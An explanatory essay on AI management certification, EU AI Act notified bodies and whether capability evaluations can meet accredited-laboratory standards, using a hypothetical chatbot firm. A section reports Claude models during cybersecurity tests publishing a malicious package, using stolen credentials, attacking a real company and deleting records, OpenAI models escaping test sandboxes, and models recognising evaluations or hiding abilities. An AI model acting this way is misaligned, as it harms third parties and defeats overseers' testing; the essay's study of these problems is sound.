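ANAB accredited its first certifier at least eight months before ISO/IEC 42006 was final. India's criteria told certifiers to work from the draft in the meantime, and that note is still in the January 2026 edition, which records only a change of office address. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements, and BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) tells certifiers that they must now comply with it. But some well-known certificates predate these requirements.

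### Following one certificate up and down

Anthropic, a frontier AI company that develops the Claude models, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Schellman issued the certificate under accreditation from ANAB. ANAB takes part in the international arrangement through APAC. APAC's members evaluate ANAB, and Global ACI evaluates APAC.

The upper part of this chain is less specific to AI than it looks, because in spring 2026 the worldwide arrangement still didn't list AI management. ANAB is the highest link known to have assessed work on AI management specifically, and when Anthropic received its certificate, ANAB did not yet have the final ISO/IEC 42006 to assess that work against. Anthropic's later surveillance audits would fall under the new rules.

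Schellman has appointed an independent committee to safeguard its impartiality, and it runs a directory where anyone can check the status of a client's certificate. But Anthropic still chooses and pays Schellman, as clients do throughout this kind of certification.

The first thing to read on the certificate is its scope, the part of the company the auditors examined. Anthropic keeps the certificate on its Trust Center, a website for compliance documents. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the name of the standard and a date but no scope. An Anthropic help page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials of its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface through which developers use its models, but refers people with free, Pro or Max accounts to a separate article. A customer therefore can't assume that the certificate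 covers every way of using Claude.

Other companies' certificates have different scopes. Amazon's first covered four named services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models. Google's covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, doesn't mention ISO/IEC 42001 in its *Product compliance status* (2026), though it lists certificates for information security and privacy. The ISO/IEC 42001 scopes all list products and services rather than what a model can or can't do, and adding a new model to a listed service doesn't by itself require a new certificate.

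A certificate also refers to the statement of applicability. For example, A-LIGN, another American certifier, issued a *Certificate of Registration* (2025) to the software company Automation Anywhere. The certificate runs for three years, cites version 1.2 of the statement, and covers the AI management system "as defined by the scope". ISO/IEC 42006 now requires every such certificate to identify the version of the statement, and to state that the certificate doesn't authorise the holder to label products or services. A product certification scheme can take the management certificate into account to avoid repeating work, but it needs its own rules for the product.

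The statement refers to a set of controls, and the ones that matter most for testing are in the group on the life cycle of AI systems. One of them requires the company to define and document how it verifies that a system meets its specification and validates that it suits its intended use, and to set criteria for using those measures. The company chooses the tests and the passing score. Neighbouring controls cover a system's requirements, the conditions it must meet before deployment, and monitoring once it is running.

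In its announcement, Anthropic lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the key elements of its management system. The certificate supports the claim that Anthropic has a process for testing and follows it, but not that the certifier tested Claude or confirmed that Anthropic's tests were good enough. Anthropic's list of voluntary commitments has separate entries for testing models before release and for external certifications.

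### What an auditor learns about a test

At Pellworth, an auditor checking the control on verification and validation would ask for the test plan and the release criteria, and compare the recorded results of a few releases with both. She would ask who could delay a release and whether anyone ever had. She would also interview the testers, because it is a common failure for nobody on the team to have read the plan.

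Such an audit can find serious problems. Suppose that at one of Pellworth's rivals the biology tests exist only in a researcher's notebook, nobody has decided what result would delay a release, and the manager signed off on the last release two days before the results came in. An auditor can discover all of this without knowing any biology. A different auditor using the same standard would probably report the same faults, and the certifier returns every year to check whether the company has corrected them. By contrast, an outside team that measures one model well in March may learn nothing about how the company will test its next model in June.

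Records also make later criticism possible. If Pellworth has kept its prompts, settings and the model's answers, an expert who doubts the 12% score can find out what the testers did. Without these records, the expert would have to repeat the test to check the score. AI management certification gives companies a commercial reason to keep such records, including companies that no government tests.

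But the auditor would have accepted Pellworth's score of 12%, although an outside team later got 60% from the same model. If the plan said that a score above 30% should stop the release, Pellworth followed its own rules when it released the model. The certificate can make matters worse if customers take it as evidence about the model and ask fewer questions. Amazon's first surveillance audit, in November 2025, ended with no findings. That is a good sign about its procedures, but it is little evidence of how well anyone had measured what the models on Bedrock can do.

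An auditor who understood elicitation could have caught the problem without running any tests. She might have asked why the testers gave the model no search tool and left its refusals in place, or how they knew the model was trying. She could then have recorded a nonconformity because the plan didn't fit the risks Pellworth itself had identified. So it matters a good deal whether the audit team has to include someone with that knowledge.

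The competence rules in ISO/IEC 42006 don't require anyone on the team to be able to rerun a capability evaluation. They don't mention elicitation or the design of tests for dangerous abilities. Every auditor needs skills in "monitoring, measurement, analysis and evaluation", but this refers to the AI management system, not the model. For example, it means knowing whether the company tracks progress towards its objectives.

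It is less clear whether anyone on the audit team must be able to criticise an evaluation. Each auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, someone on the team must know the technical side of the activity under audit, and the team must know the methods and tools of machine learning. If a client's main safety activity is testing models for dangerous capabilities, one could argue that someone on the team must understand such tests. But ISO/IEC's examples of technical areas are fields such as image recognition and uses such as fraud detection. A certifier could meet all these requirements with a language-processing engineer who had never tried to bring out a model's hidden abilities.

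Before the audit, the client must report any information that it can't show the audit team. The standard gives source code and raw data as examples. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that information. If it can't, it must tell the client that the audit won't take place until they have agreed on access. A certifier could use this rule to insist on seeing full evaluation records, but the rule doesn't require it to use the model itself. A certifier that doesn't know which records matter is also unlikely to refuse an audit because they are missing.

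A certifier can add an evaluation specialist to its team, since ISO/IEC allows outside technical experts. An accreditation body could also press for one when it reviews the certifier's competence criteria. But it would have to rely on the general wording about technical areas, and the certifier might resist because it wrote the criteria and would have to pay for the specialist.

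## Who may assess high-risk AI systems under EU law?

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, and a company can buy it from an unaccredited certifier. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is stricter. Before a company may sell an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk, the system must be assessed against the Act's requirements. The company may often do this assessment itself, but otherwise it has to hire a notified body.

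Most notified bodies are private firms, and many already assess products such as lifts or medical devices. A firm that wants to assess AI applies to its country's notifying authority, which checks its competence and independence, designates it for particular types of AI system and monitors it afterwards. The authority reports each designation to the European Commission and the other member states. This official report is called notification, according to *Notification*, a guide by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

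According to Jacobs and colleagues at DAkkS, accreditation is the preferred way for a firm to show its competence. A firm that meets the relevant ISO standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements for notified bodies that the standard covers. But the notifying authority decides whether to designate the firm, and even an accredited firm may not assess high-risk systems until it has been designated.

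The Commission must also investigate, where necessary, when there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence, according to the legal text in *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*, part of the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act. The notifying authority must then give the Commission the information it has. No public authority oversees Global ACI in this way.

### When a company needs an outside assessor

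An AI system can be high-risk because of what people use it for or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including some in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management. Section A of Annex I lists product laws, such as those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. An AI system that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if that law requires an outside assessment of the product.

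The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and those for products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. In the table, the provider is the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name.

| AI system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
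| Any other biometric system | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| System for another listed use, such as education or employment | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in a product under Section A of Annex I | A notified body, unless the product law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards and these also cover all the AI requirements | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery, vehicles or aircraft | Whoever the law for that sector names | Depends on the sector |

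A company that sells software for ranking job applicants assesses its own product, and no outsider has to check the result before the software goes on sale. A company that sells emotion recognition may need a notified body to assess its product. Special rules apply to biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities.

Harmonised standards are European standards that bring a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission asked the European standards organisations in May 2023 to write a set for high-risk AI, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated that month. Until the rest are finished, no provider can fully follow the standards, so every provider of a new biometric system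 would need a notified body unless the Commission adopts common specifications instead. Once the standards are complete, many providers will be able to assess themselves, and notified bodies could lose much of this work just as they gain experience with it.

If Pellworth markets its chatbot for pharmacists as software that informs decisions about treatment, the chatbot may count as a medical device, and a notified body must assess most devices above the lowest risk class. The chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it can discuss drugs.

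Even then, the notified body would assess the chatbot against the requirements for high-risk systems. The legislators give bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as examples of the risks behind these requirements, but don't include the risk that the model could help a user write malware. If the underlying language model counts as general-purpose, the Commission's AI Office supervises it, and no notified body has to examine it as a model.

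### The staff a notified body needs

Article 31 of the Act sets the conditions for notified bodies. They must be legal entities in a member state, and their organisation and reporting lines must inspire confidence in their results, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 31*. They must also be independent of AI providers and other interested parties, keep clients' information confidential and carry liability insurance, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 31*.

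The staffing rule matters most for judging AI. A notified body must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience and knowledge of "the relevant types of AI systems, data and data computing", as quoted by Mishcon de Reya. These staff must also know the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers of AI management, is more precise than Article 31 because it specifies years of work, hours of training and days of auditing. Article 31 has no such numbers, so the notifying authority decides what is enough, and two machine learning engineers might satisfy one authority but not another. Article 31 is stricter in other respects. It requires expertise that is permanently available and relevant to the type of AI system under assessment, whereas an audit team for ISO/IEC 42001 examines how a company manages its AI.

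The Act also lets notified bodies subcontract to other firms, which ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't allow certifiers to do. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 33 AI Act Subsidiaries of notified bodies and subcontracting*, the provider must agree, the subcontractor must meet the requirements of Article 31, and the notified body remains fully responsible for the work. A notified body that knew little about testing language models could therefore hire a specialist evaluator. But the specialist would have to be as independent as the notified body, which could exclude evaluators with close ties to AI developers. Article 31 also requires the notified body to have enough expertise of its own to evaluate outsiders' work.

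### Procedures borrowed from product law

Annex VII sets out the Act's own procedure for notified bodies. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, can run its own tests, and returns later to check that the provider still follows its procedures. For this work, EA prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers.

Within the high-risk categories, though, only biometric systems go through Annex VII in full. AI in a regulated product follows the procedure for that product. Jacobs and colleagues mapped these procedures law by law. Most come from a 2008 decision that offers legislators eight standard modules, A to H. In Module A, the manufacturer checks its own product. In Module B, a notified body examines a specimen of the product, and the manufacturer can then use Module C to confirm that later units match it.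 In Module H, a notified body approves the manufacturer's whole quality system. Each module appears in at least one law, and manufacturers of some boats can choose among up to eight routes.

Legislators chose these modules for physical hazards, mostly before anyone expected AI in the products. An assessor can learn a good deal about the next thousand gas valves by examining one specimen. A specimen of an AI system is less informative, because the system may keep learning after sale or behave in ways that nobody could predict from its design. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of a feedback loop that makes a system more biased over time. They conclude that a notified body has to examine both the system and the organisation behind it, and keep checking. Under the original Act, a manufacturer that used Modules B and C never had to show a notified body how it managed its AI.

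The Commission's omnibus proposal would have added an audit of the quality system but dropped the document review and the possibility of tests. The paper, which the journal accepted in March 2026, warned that this would reverse the problem. A manufacturer using Module H could have obtained approval without anyone examining the AI itself. The final text of July 2026 avoids this by requiring the audit, the document review and later surveillance, and by letting the notified body run tests.

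They didn't fix another problem that the paper describes. AI in a product is high-risk only if the law on that product already requires an outside assessment, so adding AI to a harmless product can make it dangerous without changing its category. The most worrying gap concerns medical devices made for an individual patient, which need no outside assessment unless they are implants in the highest risk class. Custom-made software that informs a diagnosis could therefore escape the AI requirements altogether, even if a mistake could kill the patient. The paper suggests this was probably an oversight and calls for an urgent correction.

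The omnibus instead narrowed the definition of a safety component. It now excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software for a single patient is exempt from the requirements themselves, which the manufacturer could check without an outsider. Two possible defences don't explain that exemption. One is that the medical device law protects patients in other ways, and the other is that sending every product with some AI in it to an outside assessor would overwhelm the few firms able to do the work.

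Jacobs and colleagues are happier with the standards for the assessors. EA prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for most of the borrowed procedures too. For Module H it often prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of management systems, but adds that auditors must be able to make professional judgements about the product. In three cases it prefers the standard for inspection bodies, and Jacobs and colleagues find that none of these cases leaves a high-risk system only partly examined.

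EA's preferences aren't binding, and they settle less than the paper suggests. ISO/IEC 17065 suits the form of the procedure, which reviews a product as well as an organisation. But the standard applies to certifiers of every kind of product, so it can't specify what an assessor must know to judge a language model's test results. That still depends on how the notifying authority and the accreditation body interpret the general wording of Article 31.

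### What changed in July 2026

Legislators said they postponed the rules mainly because the standards, national authorities and assessment bodies were late. They also tried to make it easier to become a notified body.

A firm that seeks designation under both the AI Act and a product law can now submit one application and go through one joint assessment. This is possible only if the product law provides for it, as the laws on medical devices and diagnostic tests do. A firm already designated under several product laws has to apply only once for AI, and its AI designation then counts for all of them.

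Firms that are already notified bodies for products may assess AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act, but they must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. They qualify only if, as part of their existing notification, an authority checked them against four paragraphs of Article 31, including the one on staff who know the relevant types of AI. An authority that approved a lift inspector ten years ago is unlikely to have asked about machine learning. Few firms will qualify if authorities apply this condition strictly, but otherwise firms will assess AI based only on their knowledge of the products.

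A recital in the explanatory preamble limits the interim powers to 18 months from 27 July 2026, so they would end in January 2028, six months before manufacturers need any AI assessment for their products. The article sets only the deadline for applying and doesn't state when the powers end. A firm still waiting for its designation in August 2028 could keep or lose clients, depending on whether its authority follows the recital or the article.

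Some systems will avoid assessment for longer. If a provider has sold even one unit of a type and model before the rules apply, it can keep selling that design without an AI assessment until it changes the design significantly. Pellworth could launch version 3 of its chatbot in July 2028 and sell it for years without an assessment. Replacing the chatbot's language model would presumably count as a significant change, though the omnibus doesn't mention that case.

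Other amendments affect what a notified body gets to see. Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger firms that the EU calls small mid-caps, may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. This saves money for a company with a simple product, but a small company can also build a complicated product on someone else's model. The model's supplier must then agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The EU has now made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, which strengthens a notified body's position when it asks for evidence the provider doesn't have.

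The omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B of Annex I, so most of the AI Act no longer applies to machinery. By 2 August 2028 the Commission must add requirements for AI to the machinery rules and ensure a consistent level of protection, but it doesn't have to carry over Article 31. A firm that assesses an industrial robot with AI safety functions will need to be competent under machinery law, but won't need a designation under the AI Act.

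### One code for all generative AI

Like an accreditation, a designation has a scope, and the omnibus added an annex of codes to describe it. Eleven codes stand for the product laws in Section A, and three more for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. A firm applying for designation combines these with codes for the technology inside the system.

| Code | Technology |
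|---|---|
| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 | Machine learning on structured data |
| AIH 0202 | Machine learning on signals and audio |
| AIH 0203 | Machine learning on text |
| AIH 0204 | Machine learning on images and video |
| AIH 0205 | Machine learning systems that learn from their environment |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models |
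| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

If Pellworth's chatbot were a medical device, it would need a notified body with the code for medical devices and AIH 0301. The legislators wanted the codes to ensure that notified bodies are fully competent for the systems they assess. The codes divide older kinds of machine learning quite finely, so a firm can't use its knowledge of image recognition to claim a code for audio. But they don't divide generative AI at all, so a firm that has only examined image generators would apply for the same technology code as one that has spent years testing language models. APAC's single entry for all laboratory testing has the same weakness.

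There is a decent argument for giving generative systems a single code, because one general-purpose model may now handle text, images and sound. But the legislators could have divided them by something other than type of data, such as whether a system only answers questions or can also use tools. The notifying authority may still look beyond the code and ask a firm what it has tested. The Commission can also add or withdraw codes without a new law, although Parliament and the governments have three months to object.

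Two codes may overlap for agentic AI, which plans and acts with little supervision. AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies that no other code covers, and the annex names agentic AI as an example. But many agents run on general-purpose models, which AIH 0301 already covers, so an agent that reads a patient's file and orders tests could fall under either code or both. A cautious firm will apply for both, but one with only AIH 0301 could argue that it may assess agents too, and authorities in different countries might rule differently.

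### Assessments on behalf of the Commission

The omnibus also amended Article 75, which now appears to give the Commission a large role in testing. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the system's provider, or another company in its group, developed. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. If one of these systems is high-risk and needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for assessing and testing it before it goes on sale.

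The AI Office is responsible for the testing, but EU law requires the Commission to entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The Commission can immediately withdraw a task from a body that performs it badly. The provider pays the notified body directly.

Few systems are likely to take this route. Among systems built on their provider's own model, Article 75 excludes those related to the regulated products in Annex I. That leaves mainly biometric systems, such as emotion recognition that a large AI company builds on its own model, because the other listed uses don't need an outside assessment. As a medical device, Pellworth's chatbot wouldn't qualify for this route, even though Pellworth trained the model.

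The arrangement has one advantage over the ordinary one, in that a notified body has less reason to please the provider. Critics of the Act object that private assessors have contracts with the companies they assess. Here the provider applies to the Commission, which passes the task to a notified body and can take it back. But the Commission can only choose among existing notified bodies. If none of them is good at testing generative AI, the AI Office can't do the assessment instead, at least on the wording of the article.

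### Who can designate, and when

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their notifying authorities and the market surveillance authorities that monitor systems already on sale. By 17 June 2026, nine had named both, twelve had named one or had plans, and six had named neither, according to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that follows the Act. Germany has since passed its law, so at least ten have now named both.

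EU countries have chosen very different bodies as notifying authorities. Hungary chose its accreditation authority, so the same organisation can accredit a firm and designate it. Italy chose its digital agency, Lithuania its innovation agency and Cyprus its communications commissioner, while Slovenia divided the work among five authorities. Sweden's government has proposed its accreditation board and its medicines agency. An accreditation body knows how to examine assessors, and a digital agency may know more about AI, but a notifying authority needs both kinds of knowledge to judge whether a firm's staff are competent.

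Germany's law implementing the AI Act came into force on 29 July 2026, after the upper house approved it on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), an article by a law firm. The law, published in the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), leaves products with the authorities that already notify bodies for them and the organisations that already assess and monitor those bodies. For biometrics, the Federal Office for Information Security notifies bodies for the time being, and DAkkS assesses and monitors them. A designation takes effect only if neither the Commission nor another member state objects.

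Authorities that lack knowledge of AI, as well as DAkkS, may consult members of the EU's scientific panel of independent experts, and can ask a new competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur for support with complex decisions. Both are optional, so an authority has to recognise when it needs help. Simmons & Simmons also criticise the law for spreading oversight across many authorities without a binding way to settle disagreements. The German authorities for radio equipment and medical devices could therefore interpret the staffing rule in Article 31 differently.

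While the omnibus was still a proposal, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation could begin only after the EU and national rules were in place, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices. Team-NB expected bottlenecks and differences in national practice, and feared "a failed implementation of the AI Act for medical devices". It also pointed out that the lack of standards makes each assessment more complex, because the assessor has to work out what a general legal requirement means for a particular device.

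Team-NB's members would benefit from quick and simple designation, so they have a reason to give the warning. Some of Team-NB's conditions have since been met, as the codes are now part of the Act and German firms have an authority to apply to. But the warning still applies to countries that haven't named an authority.

The deadline for biometrics is even sooner, and the interim powers don't cover it because only bodies notified under product laws have them. A firm that wants to assess face recognition under the AI Act has until 2 December 2027, about a year from now, to obtain its designation and finish its first assessments. After that date, providers can't launch new biometric systems in the EU without such an assessment, unless the missing standards or common specifications are ready in time for them to assess themselves.

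## Can a test of a model's capabilities meet the rules for an accredited laboratory?

A notified body may test an AI system itself, and an auditor may review tests that a company has run. In both cases, someone has to decide whether the results are reliable. For most products, regulators and buyers rely on laboratories accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, because assessors examine how these laboratories get their results as well as how they keep their records. The standard isn't limited to physical measurement, so a firm that tests language models could apply for accreditation.

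China's accreditation body, CNAS, publishes the standard's text as *Accreditation criteria for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2018). The technical clauses require a laboratory to use methods that suit their purpose, control test conditions, state how uncertain the result is, link it to a reference, and compare its work with that of other laboratories. A capability evaluation could satisfy most of these requirements if the laboratory made only a narrow claim, such as that one version of a model, with one set of tools, solved 60% of a list of tasks. Satisfying them would be harder if the customer wanted to know more broadly what the model can do.

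### Choosing a valid method

A laboratory that follows a published standard method only has to verify that it can carry the method out properly. If it designs its own method or changes a standard one, it has to validate the method, which means showing that the method suits its intended use. It can do this by testing items whose true values it knows, comparing its results with those of another method, or varying details of the procedure to see whether the results change.

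No international standard yet tells laboratories how to measure what a language model can do, so a laboratory would have to validate its own method. This would be difficult because changing the details of a test can change its results. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) measured the effect of one such detail, the scaffold that organizes a model's work. The study used five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model was to attempt every question three times with each of three scaffolds. One let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another made it write a full plan before using any tools, and the third split the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder questions, changing the scaffold moved the accuracy of Claude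 Opus 4.7 by 28 points, but that of GPT-5.5 by only about 6.

The 28-point gap leaves out runs that a software defect spoiled. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simplest scaffold also came with a different web tool, which may explain part of the difference. But even 14 points is a large gap, and many scores are published without naming the scaffold.

Starace had expected more capable models to depend less on the scaffold, but the results didn't support this. No scaffold was best for every model. On the harder questions, the scaffold with a planner, actor and reviewer did better than the simple loop with Anthropic's models, but not with Google's or OpenAI's. A laboratory that validated a scaffold on one company's model therefore couldn't assume that it suited another's. Some accreditation bodies grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory adapt its methods within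 limits without a new assessment each time, but the laboratory still has to validate each change.

Two other studies that Starace cites are more encouraging. Ndzomga (2026) compared 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks, and found that models' rankings stayed stable even where their scores became hard to predict. A laboratory might therefore validate a method for ranking models well before it could validate one for measuring how capable each model is. Gringras (2026) found that scaffolds had only small effects on safety benchmarks as long as the question format stayed the same.

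Whether a test is valid depends on what the laboratory says it has measured. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability that leaves out how the testers elicited it is really a claim about a testing configuration. ISO/IEC 17025 already encourages laboratories to limit their claims in this way, because it requires a test report to identify the method and state that the results relate only to the items tested. A report on the model of Pellworth, the hypothetical chatbot company, could correctly state that version 3 solved 60% of the tasks with a search tool and two hours per task. A regulator who concluded that version 3 can't do the other 40% would be going beyond what the laboratory measured.

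Testers sometimes train a model further to bring out an ability, which raises the question of whether they are still testing the same item. This is a bit like hardening a steel sample before measuring its strength. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes that training elicits a capability if it only makes the model more reliable at things it could already do, and creates one if it lets the model do something new. The type of training doesn't determine which has happened, so a laboratory would have to find out case by case. A regulator may not care about the difference if anyone can download the model, since a criminal could train it too. An accredited laboratory would still have to report whether it tested Pellworth's model or a modified copy.

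### Controlling the conditions

A laboratory must ensure that its premises and surroundings don't spoil its results, and must monitor and record any conditions that could. For a capability evaluation, these conditions include the model's version, the tools and time it gets, and its access to the internet. A laboratory can easily record some of this by logging every command, but the model often runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can change it. Starace could fix most of the models to a particular version, but not Google's, which was only available as a preview.

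In 2026 several tests went wrong because the conditions weren't what the testers thought. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside partner had built all four tests, each with a fictional scenario, a target machine and a hidden piece of data for the model to retrieve. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

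In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model mistook the real internet for a full replica and stopped when it detected the mistake. The remaining incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

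Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, and disclosed them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found the fourth only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. METR is now investigating the incidents independently. After finding the fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

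This is probably where accreditation would help most. An assessor who knew nothing about language models could still ask how a laboratory checks that a machine is isolated and ask to see the network log. ISO/IEC 17025 also requires a laboratory that finds defective work to identify which earlier results are affected and, where necessary, tell its customers and recall the work. Anthropic has done much of this voluntarily and now sets requirements for partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

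But isolation is not always the right test condition. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access when the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. So a model can also change its own test conditions, which samples of steel or concrete rarely do.

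The model's beliefs about the test matter too, and they are much harder to control than a network connection. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely took this at face value. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, Anthropic had concluded that the model was biased towards that belief and that the company should not have relied on the model's stated beliefs. When Anthropic recreated the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because the recreation was itself a simulation, Anthropic is cautious about what these results imply for the real world.

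*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research finding that frontier models, when asked, can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that this ability grows with model size. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. An accredited laboratory ought to do the same if it thinks the test conditions have made a result invalid.

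The effect on results is less clear. *SayDo* (2026), which tests whether models act safely in chat and when controlling a simulated robot, found signs that the model suspected a test in 19% of hazardous single-question episodes and 6% of hazardous continuous-control episodes. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But in one episode, a model suspected a test and considered refusing, then carried out the hazardous instruction. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that editing the written reasoning of openly available models to add or remove such suspicions barely changed their answers.

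Most of this evidence concerns whether a model behaves well, while the worry in a capability evaluation is that the model might hide what it can do, but the measurement problem is similar. A laboratory could record how often a model seemed to suspect a test and report the figure, as it might for the humidity of a room. *SayDo* shows that this is feasible, since two automated classifiers from different model families gave similar rates. But the classifiers can only read reasoning that the model writes down, and OpenAI's models returned theirs too rarely for firm conclusions. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations, which made it behave during tests as it did with real users. A laboratory could use that technique only if the developer gave it access to the model's internals.

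### Two laboratories, one model

Measurement uncertainty is the range around a result in which the true value plausibly lies. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to account for every significant contribution to it. If the test doesn't allow a rigorous calculation, the laboratory must still estimate the uncertainty from theory or experience.

Suppose Pellworth sends its model to two accredited laboratories, and both give it the same 200 tasks. Laboratory A reports that the model solved 60% of them, plus or minus 6.8 points. Laboratory B gives the model better tools and reports 74%, plus or minus 6.1 points. Both have used the standard formula for a percentage, at 95% confidence:

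- Laboratory A: 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) ≈ 0.068
- Laboratory B: 1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 200) ≈ 0.061

Organisers of proficiency tests have a score for comparing results like these. It divides the difference between the results by their combined uncertainty:

(74 − 60) / √(6.8² + 6.1²) = 14 / 9.1 ≈ 1.5

A score of 1 or less means that the stated uncertainties can account for the difference between the laboratories' results. At 1.5, they can't. The score even slightly understates the disagreement, because the formula treats the laboratories' errors as independent. Both laboratories used the same tasks, so an unlucky choice of hard tasks would have lowered both results and wouldn't explain much of the gap between them.

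Neither laboratory has made an arithmetic mistake. The 6.8 points show roughly how much the result might change if Laboratory A drew another 200 tasks of the same kind and ran the model in the same way. They don't include any uncertainty from elicitation, and a bigger test would not fix that. With 2,000 tasks and the same percentages, the uncertainties would shrink to about 2.1 and 1.9 points and the score would rise to about 4.9, which would indicate a sharper disagreement.

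Each laboratory could add an allowance of 7.5 points for elicitation, which, combined with the sampling error in the usual way, would bring the score down to 1. But Laboratory A would then report a range of about 50% to 70%, which still excludes the 74% that Laboratory B observed. This happens because poor tools usually push a result down, while a plus-or-minus range is meant for errors that are equally likely in both directions.

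The 7.5-point figure also comes from the disagreement itself, so nobody could have known it in advance. A laboratory working alone would have to estimate its allowance from published studies, and these suggest much larger numbers. Starace's figure was 28 points, and Pimpale and colleagues (2025) reported a 29-point gap for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The model solved 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. A laboratory that allowed for a gap of that size could report 60% and still not rule out 89%.

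Laboratory B got 74%, but another team with a better scaffold or some extra training might get 85%. According to Starace, METR treats its published estimates of how long a task AI models can complete as reasonable lower bounds. It spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and did less for the others. The model could also score below Laboratory A's 60% on new tasks if it saw tasks similar to the test's during training.

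ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory that declares whether an item meets a limit to have a rule for handling uncertainty. Suppose a regulator bans the release of any model that can solve more than 70% of these tasks. Laboratory A's range, from about 53% to 67%, lies entirely below the limit, so it can declare that the model passes. Laboratory B's range, from about 68% to 80%, includes the limit, so it can't declare a pass. Both laboratories have followed the rules, but Pellworth has a good commercial reason to hire Laboratory A next time.

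Better statistics would improve the estimate of uncertainty from sampling. In its audit of the evidence on AI progress, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) cites a 2026 report on statistical models for AI evaluation by NIST, the American standards agency. But no statistical model of the 200 tasks can show what the AI would have done with a tool it didn't have.

### Finding a reference

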